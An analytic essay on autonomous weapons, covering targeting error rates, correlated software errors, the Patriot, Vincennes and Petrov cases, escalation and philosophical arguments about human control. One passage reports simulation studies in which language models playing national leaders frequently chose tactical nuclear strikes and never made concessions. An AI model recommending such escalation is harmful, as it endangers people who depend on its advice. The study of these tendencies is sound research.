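Robots have become much better at hitting a chosen target. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the American think tank CSIS, autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so crews could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This was partly because the drones no longer needed a steady radio link or a highly skilled pilot. They still weren't very precise, and Ukrainian forces expected them to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. CSIS based the report on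 dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom had a financial interest in selling drones.

There seems to be no comparable public figure from 2025 or 2026 for how often robots choose the right target. CSIS reports that recognition software could lock on to targets from an average of 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* reports that a Ukrainian system detects Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds. Neither figure helps to estimate how often such systems mistake a civilian vehicle, such as a tractor, for a military one.

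Such a figure would be hard to obtain. Someone would have to identify each person killed, often behind enemy lines, and count the civilians the software had examined and left alone. Even the manufacturer's account of Bakhmut relies on what pilots could see from the air afterwards. There also can't have been many fully autonomous attacks to study, because Ukrainian forces still left decisions to attack to people when CSIS published its report.

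A Russian drone killed three people in July 2026 after missing a target that its software had apparently identified correctly. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), drawing on New York Times reporting, describes how the drone flew to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where its onboard software picked out propane tanks of a kind it was trained to identify. The drone missed the tanks and hit a wall, killing the three people, who were sheltering nearby. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, but they did find readable, unencrypted code for recognising objects, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026).

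Better aim might have saved those three people, as might software that detected people nearby and called off the attack, but better recognition of propane tanks would not have. The people who sent the drone could also have decided not to attack a petrol station.

Machines can also kill by malfunctioning. Lin and colleagues describe a semi-autonomous cannon that malfunctioned in South Africa in 2007, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. A fair comparison of robots with soldiers has to count such accidents as well as recognition errors.

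### Why a small error rate can mean many civilians

Suppose a manufacturer reports that its targeting software detects 95% of combatants and wrongly flags only 2% of civilians. A commander uses it in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are combatants. It flags 95 combatants and 198 of the 9,900 civilians, so about two-thirds of the people it flags are civilians.

The manufacturer could truthfully call this software 98% accurate, because it classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 people correctly. Software that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate in the same town.

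In general, if *p* is the share of people who are combatants, *d* the share of combatants the software detects, and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are combatants is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When combatants are rare, this share depends mostly on *f*. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would add five combatants to the list and remove no civilians, while lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would cut the number of civilians on it to about 10.

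| Place | False-positive rate | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town: 10,000 people, 100 of them combatants | 2% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| The same town | 0.1% | 95 | about 10 | 91% |
| Front line: 1,000 people, 900 of them combatants | 2% | 855 | 2 | almost 100% |

The same software can therefore be fairly safe on a front line that civilians have left and disastrous in a town. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, also concedes in *Robots and respect* (2016) that robots may reliably tell military from civilian targets in submarine warfare, in air combat and against tanks, where few civilians are present or the targets are distinctive. He expects them to fail in cities, against insurgents or infantry, for the foreseeable future.

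A flag does not have to lead to an attack, because people may check the list first, as Israeli officers were supposed to do with Lavender, a system that marked suspected fighters in Gaza. The two rates are also linked, because both change with the certainty threshold. A higher threshold spares more civilians but misses more combatants. Under Arkin's third premise, a robot need not defend itself, so it can use a high threshold. But a commander desperate to stop infiltrators can lower it.

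Drones can also watch a town for weeks, which gives errors time to accumulate. Suppose software with a false-positive rate of 0.1% examines each of a town's 9,900 civilians once a day, and its errors are independent from one day to the next. After 30 days, it would have flagged about 293 civilians at least once.

### The same error in every copy

If the errors come from chance events, such as a flicker of light at the wrong moment, a second look will catch most of them. In the town with the 2% rate, flagging people only if two independent looks both identify them as combatants would cut the number of wrongly flagged civilians from 198 to about four, and would lose only about five of the 95 combatants. But if the software mistakes a folded umbrella for a rifle, it will probably do so again on the second look. Another drone with the same software will probably make the same mistake, so its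 agreement adds very little evidence.

If 100 human sentries each have an independent 1% chance of mistaking a certain umbrella for a rifle, about one of them will do so. But 100 robots that run identical software and receive the same image will either all make the mistake or all avoid it. Over many umbrellas, the average number of errors could be the same, but the robots' errors would come a hundred at a time. The robots would also repeatedly misidentify the same people, such as farmers who carry metal pipes.

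Soldiers' errors aren't fully independent either. A unit that has lost a member may take revenge together, and everyone who hears a false rumour may act on it. Robots also have an advantage once someone finds a fault, because developers can correct every copy with one update, although every copy will go on making the mistake until then.

Drones bought from different companies may still share a flaw, because their recognition software can have a common source. CSIS describes Ukrainian firms selling this software on small modules that fit many kinds of drone, as well as gun turrets on ground vehicles. Engineers also often build on existing open-source vision models.

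### Unfamiliar places and deliberate deception

Recognition software learns from examples and works best on scenes that resemble them. Snow, smoke or an unfamiliar make of truck can raise its error rate, sometimes without lowering its reported certainty. CSIS lists sensor failures in harsh weather and difficulty tracking camouflaged or fast-moving targets among the reasons Ukraine was introducing autonomy gradually. The software also needed constant new data from the battlefield to stay accurate.

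Developers are collecting much more data. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence is set to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. This should help in Ukraine but may help less elsewhere, because the footage presumably shows many armoured vehicles in fields and few of the weddings and street markets that a drone could encounter in another country. If several armies buy software trained on this footage, their drones may make the same mistakes.

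An enemy will try to cause errors, for example with dummy targets, which Maksym Savanevskyi discusses in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian article on AI-guided drones. CSIS reports that software can counter some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, so people are not always harder to deceive than robots. Striking a dummy tank in an empty field wastes only a weapon, but striking one beside an inhabited house could kill a family.

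If software misses fighters dressed as civilians, a commander may lower the level of certainty it needs to flag someone as a fighter, and it will then flag more real civilians. Human soldiers also shoot civilians when they can't tell who is fighting. Still, tests in which nobody tries to fool the software probably understate its error rate in battle.

### Better than which human?

Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they typically behave, but armies can change that behaviour. When a second survey in 2007 found about as much misconduct as the first, the general commanding a division in Iraq ordered ethics training. Officers showed their soldiers clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and led discussions about them. The training took 60 to 90 minutes in total.

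Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before ethics training with 421 from the same brigade afterwards. The share who reported needless damage to property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to 59%. The study had no control group, so a change in the fighting may account for some of the improvement. Even so, a robot that narrowly outperformed the soldiers of 2006 might not outperform soldiers who had received an afternoon of ethics training.

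The most useful comparison may be between a robot and a person who has the same equipment. Several of the advantages Arkin describes come from the machine and its sensors, and don't require the machine to decide. An officer who controls a drone from a distant base is in no personal danger, so doesn't need to shoot first. The officer can use the drone's sensors, and a software governor could block the officer's attacks as easily as a robot's. But Arkin points out that distance can make killing feel unreal, and that abuses also occur with remotely controlled drones. People may also trust recognition software too readily.

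A claim that robots are "better than humans" needs to specify which humans, with what equipment, and in what conditions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1,000 similar attacks typical soldiers would wrongly kill 30 civilians, well-trained soldiers 15, autonomous robots 12, and officers with the robots' sensors and a governor 8. The robots would wrongly kill fewer civilians than either group of soldiers, but four more than the officers. If jamming stopped the officers from controlling the drones, the robots would be the least deadly remaining option.

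### Does beating soldiers make an attack permissible?

Sparrow thinks typical soldiers are arguably the wrong standard for judging robots. If a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no defence that other soldiers in similar circumstances kill three. Because innocent lives are at stake, Sparrow argues, the standard for protecting civilians from deliberate or negligent attack is perfection, and we can reasonably expect it of soldiers even though they seldom achieve it. We could defend sending a robot that we expect to violate distinction or proportionality only if the number of dead civilians were all that mattered.

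Some defenders of robots appeal to the wishes of civilians. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's argument that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone attacks on al-Qaeda militants to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. Sparrow replies that an army can't get meaningful consent to one danger by threatening people with a greater one. That seems right about consent, but the preference is still evidence about which option is less bad for the people who live there. Sparrow partly concedes this by saying that the preference carries weight because of the expected consequences.

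Lin and colleagues had sketched a reply to this kind of objection seven years earlier. They agreed with Arkin that designers should aim for a machine that performs better than humans, especially in reducing unlawful behaviour, rather than one that is ethically infallible. They thought this standard appeared low but profoundly important.

One can develop their reply by distinguishing two senses of "expect". A teacher can expect honesty from every pupil, in the sense of demanding it, while expecting that a few will cheat. Sparrow demands perfect conduct from soldiers, but complains that we can't predict it from robots. Commanders can't predict it from soldiers either. A general who had read the 2006 survey could be almost certain that some of the troops would mistreat civilians. If predictable violations make it wrong to send robots, they seem to make it wrong to send human armies too.

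Sparrow could answer that soldiers are to blame for their own crimes, whereas the people who send a robot are responsible for its predictable errors. That difference may be important, but it is hard to see why it should lead a commander to choose soldiers if they would kill more civilians. This argument depends on robots making fewer wrongful attacks, however, and nobody seems to have published figures showing that they would.

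A low error rate can be a reason to send a robot instead of a soldier on an attack that is already justified. Sparrow's objection succeeds against the stronger claim that a low error rate makes an attack permissible. Suppose a commander could wait a day for a town's residents to leave, without losing any military advantage. It would still be wrong to attack today, even with robots that would kill two civilians instead of soldiers who would kill three.

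## Does the need for speed justify removing the human decision?

A commander who can wait a day for a town to empty has time to think, but the crew of a warship under missile attack may have less than half a minute. If nobody can judge the threat and approve a shot in that time, requiring human approval means the missile gets through. Defenders of autonomy similarly argue that when the enemy jams a drone's radio link, no one can approve a strike, so an enemy gun the drone could have destroyed goes on killing people.

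In both versions of the argument, insisting on a human decision means accepting preventable deaths. The need for speed isn't enough to show this, because a machine that fires in time but at the wrong targets may kill more people than it saves, and sometimes there are other ways to gain time.

### How long a crew has to decide

If a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, or in about 28 seconds at 900 metres a second. The crew can't use all of this time, because the ship's equipment takes a few seconds to detect and classify the missile, and the interceptor has to meet it far enough away for the wreckage to miss the ship.

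Let *D* be the detection distance, *v* the missile's speed, *m* the distance from the ship at which the interceptor must meet the missile, *u* the interceptor's speed, and *s* the seconds the equipment takes. The time left for a person to decide is then (*D* − *m*)/*v* − *m*/*u* − *s*. The table uses invented but plausible values of 5 km for *m*, 1,000 metres a second for *u*, and 10 seconds for *s*.

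| Missile's speed | Time to impact from 25 km | Time left for a person | Time left if detection is at 50 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 83 seconds | 52 seconds | 135 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 28 seconds | 7 seconds | 35 seconds |

An officer may be able to press a button in seven seconds, but not find out whether a radar contact is really a missile. The problem is worse when there are several missiles. If each one takes ten seconds, an officer with 52 seconds can deal with five, so the attacker will send six. Horowitz explains that the operator of a close-in defence gun can switch it to automatic in this situation.

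The last column shows that a navy can sometimes gain time instead of removing the person from the decision, for example by using an aircraft whose radar reaches beyond the ship's horizon. How little time the crew has depends partly on earlier decisions about what equipment to buy and where to send the ship.

### Why missile defence is the strongest case

A missile has nobody aboard, so a machine that correctly shoots one down has not decided to kill anyone. Few other things fly low towards a warship at 900 metres a second, so the missile is fairly easy to recognise. The attack has also already begun, and the people at risk are the ones the weapon protects.

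These advantages depend on the setting, as the history of the American Patriot system shows. Patriot is a ground-based battery that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by a US Army engineering psychologist who worked on the system for decades, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost anything flying there would have been hostile, whereas Patriot watches the lower sky, where airliners and friendly jets also fly.

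The case for removing the human decision weakens further when the targets are people. Walking speed doesn't distinguish a fighter from a farmer, and someone on foot 500 metres from a guard post takes about six minutes to reach it, which leaves time for a human to decide. A gunman can shoot in less than a second, but a robot that isn't protecting anyone can wait to see whether the person shoots.

### What jamming does and does not justify

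Jamming cuts the person off from the weapon but doesn't shorten the time for a decision. One remedy is to let the person decide before the link fails, as with the homing drones described earlier. The higher success rates that CSIS reported in Ukraine came from autonomous navigation, with people still deciding what to attack. Those results are good evidence for autonomy in the final approach, but very little evidence for letting a drone choose its own target, as the Bakhmut drones reportedly did.

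A drone that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target can fly home instead of searching for one itself. But if it would have found a gun that was shelling a town, the gun can go on killing people, and an outnumbered army under constant jamming will often lose such chances. Those deaths are a real reason to let the drone search for itself. Whether they are a sufficient reason depends on how many people it would kill by mistake, and jamming is not evidence either way.

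### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's record against ballistic missiles during the invasion of Iraq supports the argument from speed. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of these missiles killed anyone in the coalition. Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

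The first was a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait at night. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes:

- The computer's criteria were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just the threat from Iraq.
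- The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's signal, had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. People made this decision, and their haste contributed to the mistake.

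Commanders then ordered launchers to stay on standby so that people could check again before anything fired, but the computers remained in automatic mode. In April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because of the automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

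The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military's finding somewhat differently. In the Post's account, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley thinks the crew may never have known for certain that they had fired at a jet. The difference between the accounts matters for assigning fault, but in both, several people were involved and none prevented the shot.

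The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during a campaign with only nine missile engagements, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement. This is the problem of rare targets from the previous section. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable, even though Patriot wrongly shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The Board thought that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

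More human control can also endanger people. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, so the order effectively ended Patriot's role in the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, the new rule might have led to more deaths than the two mistaken shootdowns did.

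### How sure should a crew be?

According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) course slides on these incidents, failing to stop a missile could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Suppose a contact is a missile with probability *p*, that a missile would kill *M* people if nobody stopped it, and that a mistaken shot would kill *F*. If only the number of deaths matters and a shot always works, the crew should fire when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*M* + *F*).

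If the missile would kill 100 people and the aircraft might be a friendly jet with a crew of two, a simple count of deaths says that the defenders should fire at anything with more than a 2% chance of being a missile. At that threshold, they might shoot down 49 friendly jets for every missile they stopped. Few air forces would accept this, and anyone who thinks that killing is harder to justify than failing to save would demand much more certainty. If the aircraft might be an airliner carrying 290 people, the same count raises the threshold to 74%. Any fixed threshold in weapon software would therefore be too high in some situations and too low in others.

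### What people did with a few minutes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and reported it descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis radar system had correctly recorded it climbing.

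Cox (2018) explains part of the confusion in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history of the incident. The computer had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old number to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about the old number, the crew correctly answered that the aircraft was descending, but that aircraft was the Navy jet.

The case gives some support to the argument for machines, because the crew made mistakes despite having correct radar data. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff stressed at the time that Aegis could not identify aircraft types. Software programmed to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would have killed the passengers too. On a nearby frigate, Commander David Carlson saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily and showed no sign of a fighter's electronics, and he correctly judged it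 to be civilian. He assumed that the Vincennes crew had better information and did not pass on his judgment.

The Vincennes was also short of time partly because its captain had taken it into Iranian waters, against standing orders, while pursuing the gunboats. The official investigation found that the captain had acted prudently, but Cox reports that some other naval officers blamed aggressive conduct. Waiting had also been deadly in the same gulf in May 1987, when the USS Stark never fired at the Iraqi missiles that hit it and killed 37 sailors. The United States afterwards made clear to its captains that they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first.

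Newer equipment has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another because the crew mistook them for missiles fired from Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification system was faulty and that the sailors on watch didn't know. Investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong on the information available. According to Breaking Defense (2025), they also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, which is an example of automation bias.

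Pilots make these mistakes too. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was probably responsible. A fair assessment of automatic defences has to include such human errors.

Defenders of human judgement usually cite Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when a satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he distrusted the new system and reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm.

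Petrov used his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin, which was not in the satellite data. Programmers could have written a rule about small attacks, but only if they had thought of it. Still, this is a single case, and another officer might have reported an attack. Petrov also had minutes to decide, and his choice differed from that of a missile-defence crew. An interceptor saves people from the missile it destroys, whereas a Soviet retaliation would not have stopped any warhead already in flight. Some strategists reply that a country may lose its own missiles if it waits. But a country should first try to reduce that risk by hiding its missiles or putting them on submarines, before it considers making the decision faster.

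### When both sides are fast

Even if each side's machines work as intended, they may start a fight that neither side wants. Horowitz compares this danger to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another's sales. Suppose two navies send autonomous boats into a disputed strait. One boat aims its targeting radar at the other to identify it. The other boat's software treats this as preparation for an attack and fires a warning shot, which the first boat's software treats as an attack. If each response takes two seconds and an officer needs 30 to understand what is happening, the boats can make 15 responses between them before the officer gives an order.

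Each navy might have tested its boats thoroughly, but it could not have tested them against the other's secret software. Shooting down incoming missiles is less likely to contribute to such an escalation than shooting at whoever launched them, because it destroys only missiles the other side has already fired.

Researchers have studied a related danger by having language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, play national leaders in a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 two-player games among GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

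Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, and two accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to all-out nuclear war.

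The deadline result has limited relevance to speed, because Payne set deadlines in turns and the models had no less time to compute. The deadlines made defeat final, and the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. The accidents are more instructive, since they show how much damage one malfunction can do when both sides are already close to the limit.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested single decisions instead of long games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied which real country was making the decision, and asked every question five times, for a total of 380,560 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of its answers. For the model at 23%, nearly all of these answers were threats rather than use.

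All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. Some of this variation arose because the researchers shuffled the options and used a setting that allows random variation. Even so, an official who tests a model once learns little about what it will recommend next time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models faced the same decision after the same history, with only the language changed. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

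These studies are a reason for caution about systems that plan operations or advise leaders, where giving people a few more minutes to think would usually do little harm. They provide little evidence about a ship's gun, which runs much simpler software. Developers have also released newer models since the studies, and the percentages should not be read as forecasts of war.

### If rivals do it anyway

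Some defenders of autonomy say the debate is pointless, because rivals will build faster weapons regardless and a country that keeps people in the loop will lose. Even if that prediction is correct, it doesn't by itself justify building such weapons. An enemy can also advance faster by shooting prisoners, but that doesn't permit anyone else to shoot them. If autonomous attacks wrong the civilians they endanger, they still do so when another government started the race.

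The race does change what is prudent, though. Suppose two rival countries each score 3 if both keep human control and 2 if both give it up. If only one gives it up, that country scores 4 and the other scores 1. Whatever the other does, each scores higher by giving up control, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This prisoner's dilemma gives each country a reason to join the race and both a reason to agree on limits.

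Accidents and escalation could also reduce the score to 0.5 when both countries give up control. A country would then do better to keep control even if its rival gave it up, because it would score 1 instead of 0.5. Whether the race is inevitable therefore depends partly on how dangerous the weapons are to those who use them.

Governments will be tempted to cheat on any agreement, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a weapon waits for consent, as the SGR-1 showed. Payne cites experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control, which gives governments another reason to give up that control. But Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These are only statements, but they show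 that rivals can endorse the same limit.

Agreement on other weapons is further off. Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) reports that France wants a person to remain in the loop, while the United States speaks of "appropriate levels" of human judgement. Before November's conference in Geneva, some analysts doubted that the talks could keep up with the technology. Meanwhile, a country that fears a rival's autonomous drones can build fast interceptors to shoot them down without building drones that hunt people.

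### When the argument succeeds

The argument from speed justifies removing the human decision if four conditions hold:

1. Waiting for a person would cost lives that earlier detection, evasion or shelter could not save.
2. The machine would make fewer deadly mistakes than people would in the same few seconds, given how many friendly and civilian aircraft or people are nearby.
3. The shot would stop an attack already under way, and would not begin one or retaliate for one.
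4. Someone who understands the situation has switched the weapon on for a limited area and time, and will switch it off if the situation changes.

A ship's gun that fires at a volley of missiles over an empty sea can meet all four conditions. Patriot in 2003 met the first and third when Iraqi missiles were incoming, but it kept much the same authority to fire while thousands of friendly aircraft flew past. Limiting that authority to ballistic missiles would have saved the Tornado but not the F/A-18, because in that case the computer had reported a ballistic missile. A jammed drone that searches a village for fighters will usually fail the first condition, because it can fly home, and no published evidence shows that it would meet the second.

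## Do safer soldiers and cheaper force count for or against autonomy?

An army that sends a drone instead of a crewed aircraft doesn't risk a crew's lives if the enemy shoots it down. This is a strong reason to send robots into danger, even if they are no faster or more accurate than people. Critics answer that governments will use force more readily when their own side has less to lose.

### The duty not to risk lives for nothing

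In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armies have a moral duty to use drones. He based this on a principle of unnecessary risk, quoted in full in Olsthoorn's *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022). Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal danger, unless the danger helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't. The safer means must not violate justice or make the world worse.

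Suppose a robot can destroy a roadside bomb as well as a technician can. An officer who sends the technician anyway does wrong, even if the technician comes back unhurt. But if the bomb lies against a hospital wall and only the technician can defuse it without an explosion, the risk to the technician serves a purpose, and the officer may send them.

Strawser concludes that in a justified operation an army must replace crewed aircraft with drones wherever it can do so without a significant loss of capability. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), he regards drones as the latest step in a long history of moving fighters farther from their enemies. Cruise missile crews are also far from the people they kill, and few critics object to the missiles for that reason.

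The principle doesn't by itself justify autonomy. A pilot in Nevada who controls a drone over another continent is already safe, so letting the drone choose its own targets would save no soldier's life. Autonomy might save a life if the drone's radio has a short range and the pilot has to work near the front, where the enemy can trace the signal and shell the pilot's position. Even then, Strawser thinks the objections to autonomous weapons outweigh the principle. "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible," he says in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*.

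### Protecting the minds of those who kill

The philosopher Erich Riesen thinks Strawser's principle leads further than Strawser allows. In *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Riesen argues that drones protect soldiers only from death, while autonomous weapons would also protect them from psychological harm and from "moral risk", the risk of becoming blameworthy. A shorter version, Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the argument roughly as follows:

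1. A state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal, psychological or moral risk.
2. Soldiers who make life-and-death decisions, even from a distance, may suffer depression, post-traumatic stress or guilt.
3. With autonomous weapons, fewer soldiers would have to make such decisions.
4. No other feasible method would reduce these risks as far.
5. A state fighting a just war therefore has a strong reason to use autonomous weapons, once they obey the laws of war as well as the average weapon under human control.

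Unlike Arkin's argument, Riesen's doesn't depend on robots making fewer mistakes than people. Riesen claims only that his argument is strong enough to count against a ban on development now, and accepts that other reasons might outweigh it.

Some evidence supports the second premise. One drone pilot's comparison of the work to a video game became a lasting part of public debate. But Olsthoorn cites research on British Reaper drone crews by Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain, who found that physical distance did not automatically make them emotionally detached. The crew of a low-flying Tornado jet could be more detached than a Reaper crew. This is plausible because a drone crew may watch one person for weeks, as the Predator pilot in Afghanistan did. Drone pilots can also suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done or witnessed something they believe was wrong.

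Some crews suffer, but it doesn't follow that many do, or that autonomy would help much. Someone who supervises 20 autonomous drones and reacts too late to stop one from killing a family may still feel guilty for years. An army could also help its crews by giving them shorter shifts and better treatment, which weakens the fourth premise.

Riesen's case for reducing moral risk is more unusual. It compares two ways of deciding on a drone strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of 11 ethicists, civilians and officers votes in secret. In the example, both would wrongly approve the strike. Riesen prefers the panel because the badness of being blameworthy supposedly grows faster than the amount of blame, much as one person's agony is worse than mild pain spread among a hundred people. If the badness were the square of the amount of blame,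 it would be 121 for one commander with 11 units of blame, but a total of 11 for 11 people with one unit each.

Riesen thinks autonomous weapons would spread blame in the same way, among designers, testers, officers and regulators. But the panel is made up of people, and an army could set one up without giving a robot any authority. Sharing blame may also make each person less careful. Riesen replies that a machine behaves the same however many people share the blame for it, but the engineers who test it and the commander who deploys it might still be less careful.

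Riesen's other argument is that robots could spare the lives of enemy fighters and civilians. An army ought to use non-lethal force when it can achieve its aims that way without unnecessary risk to its soldiers. Soldiers who try to disarm a gunman instead of shooting him may die, but a robot can try without risking a soldier's life. Riesen cites John Canning's hope for a machine that would attack weapons rather than people. It might disarm a man who carries a rifle only to protect his family, without killing him. Riesen accepts that this argument applies equally to remotely controlled robots.

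### Savings in labour, and rescue work

Robots can take over work that is tedious or deadly. Lin and colleagues cite news reports that the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, which had neutralised 10,000 roadside bombs by 2007. Such bombs had caused over 40% of American casualties in Iraq. Robots could also take samples after a nuclear or chemical attack, a job that has killed people on survey teams. These are good reasons to use robots but weaker reasons to make them autonomous, since most robots in use then were semi-autonomous at best.

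Autonomy matters more when there are too few people to control the machines. To fly 100 drones, an army must train 100 pilots if each drone needs its own, but only ten if one person can direct ten drones. Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, considers this crucial for Ukraine in its war against Russia.

Rescue services are also short of people after an earthquake, and machines that could search ruins unaided would leave more of them free to dig and treat survivors. One expert interviewed by Christen and colleagues thought that border surveillance systems could detect people lost in the Texas desert and send help before they died of thirst. Another warned that a rescue robot might favour victims from large homes or wealthy neighbourhoods. Supervisors should look for that bias, but a somewhat biased search will usually save more people than no search.

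### Moving the danger to civilians

Protecting soldiers can put other people in danger, which the sociologist Martin Shaw calls risk transfer. Olsthoorn gives the example of NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, which killed about 500 civilians while NATO had no combat deaths. The military ethicist Martin Cook noted that flying lower would have made the bombing more precise but put the aircrews in more danger. The political philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must accept limited additional danger to reduce the danger to civilians.

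Drones may remove this conflict, because they can fly lower and slower than crewed aircraft and give their operators a better view. Olsthoorn argues that if a crewed aircraft would endanger more civilians, the only reason to insist on one would be to prove one's valour. That seems right if the army would have carried out the same attack without drones. But governments also use drones where they would not send a pilot, as the United States did in Pakistan and Yemen. Without drones, the United States might not have carried out those attacks, which would have put fewer civilians at risk.

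Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that the crucial moral question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons would. Fairness depends on more than the total number of deaths. Suppose sending robots instead of a patrol would save four soldiers but kill two more villagers. Fewer people would die, but the villagers could still complain that the army had protected its soldiers by putting villagers in greater danger.

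### Fewer mistakes per strike, but more strikes

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes a year, and 2% of them, or 20, are wrongful. It then buys autonomous drones that cut the rate of wrongful strikes to 1%. Because the drones endanger no soldiers and need few pilots, the army now carries out 5,000 strikes a year, of which 50 are wrongful. Civilians are in more danger overall, even though each strike is less likely to be wrongful.

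The number of wrongful strikes is the error rate times the number of strikes, so halving the error rate reduces wrongful strikes only if the number of strikes less than doubles. In this example, the army would make as many wrongful strikes as before if it carried out 2,000 strikes.

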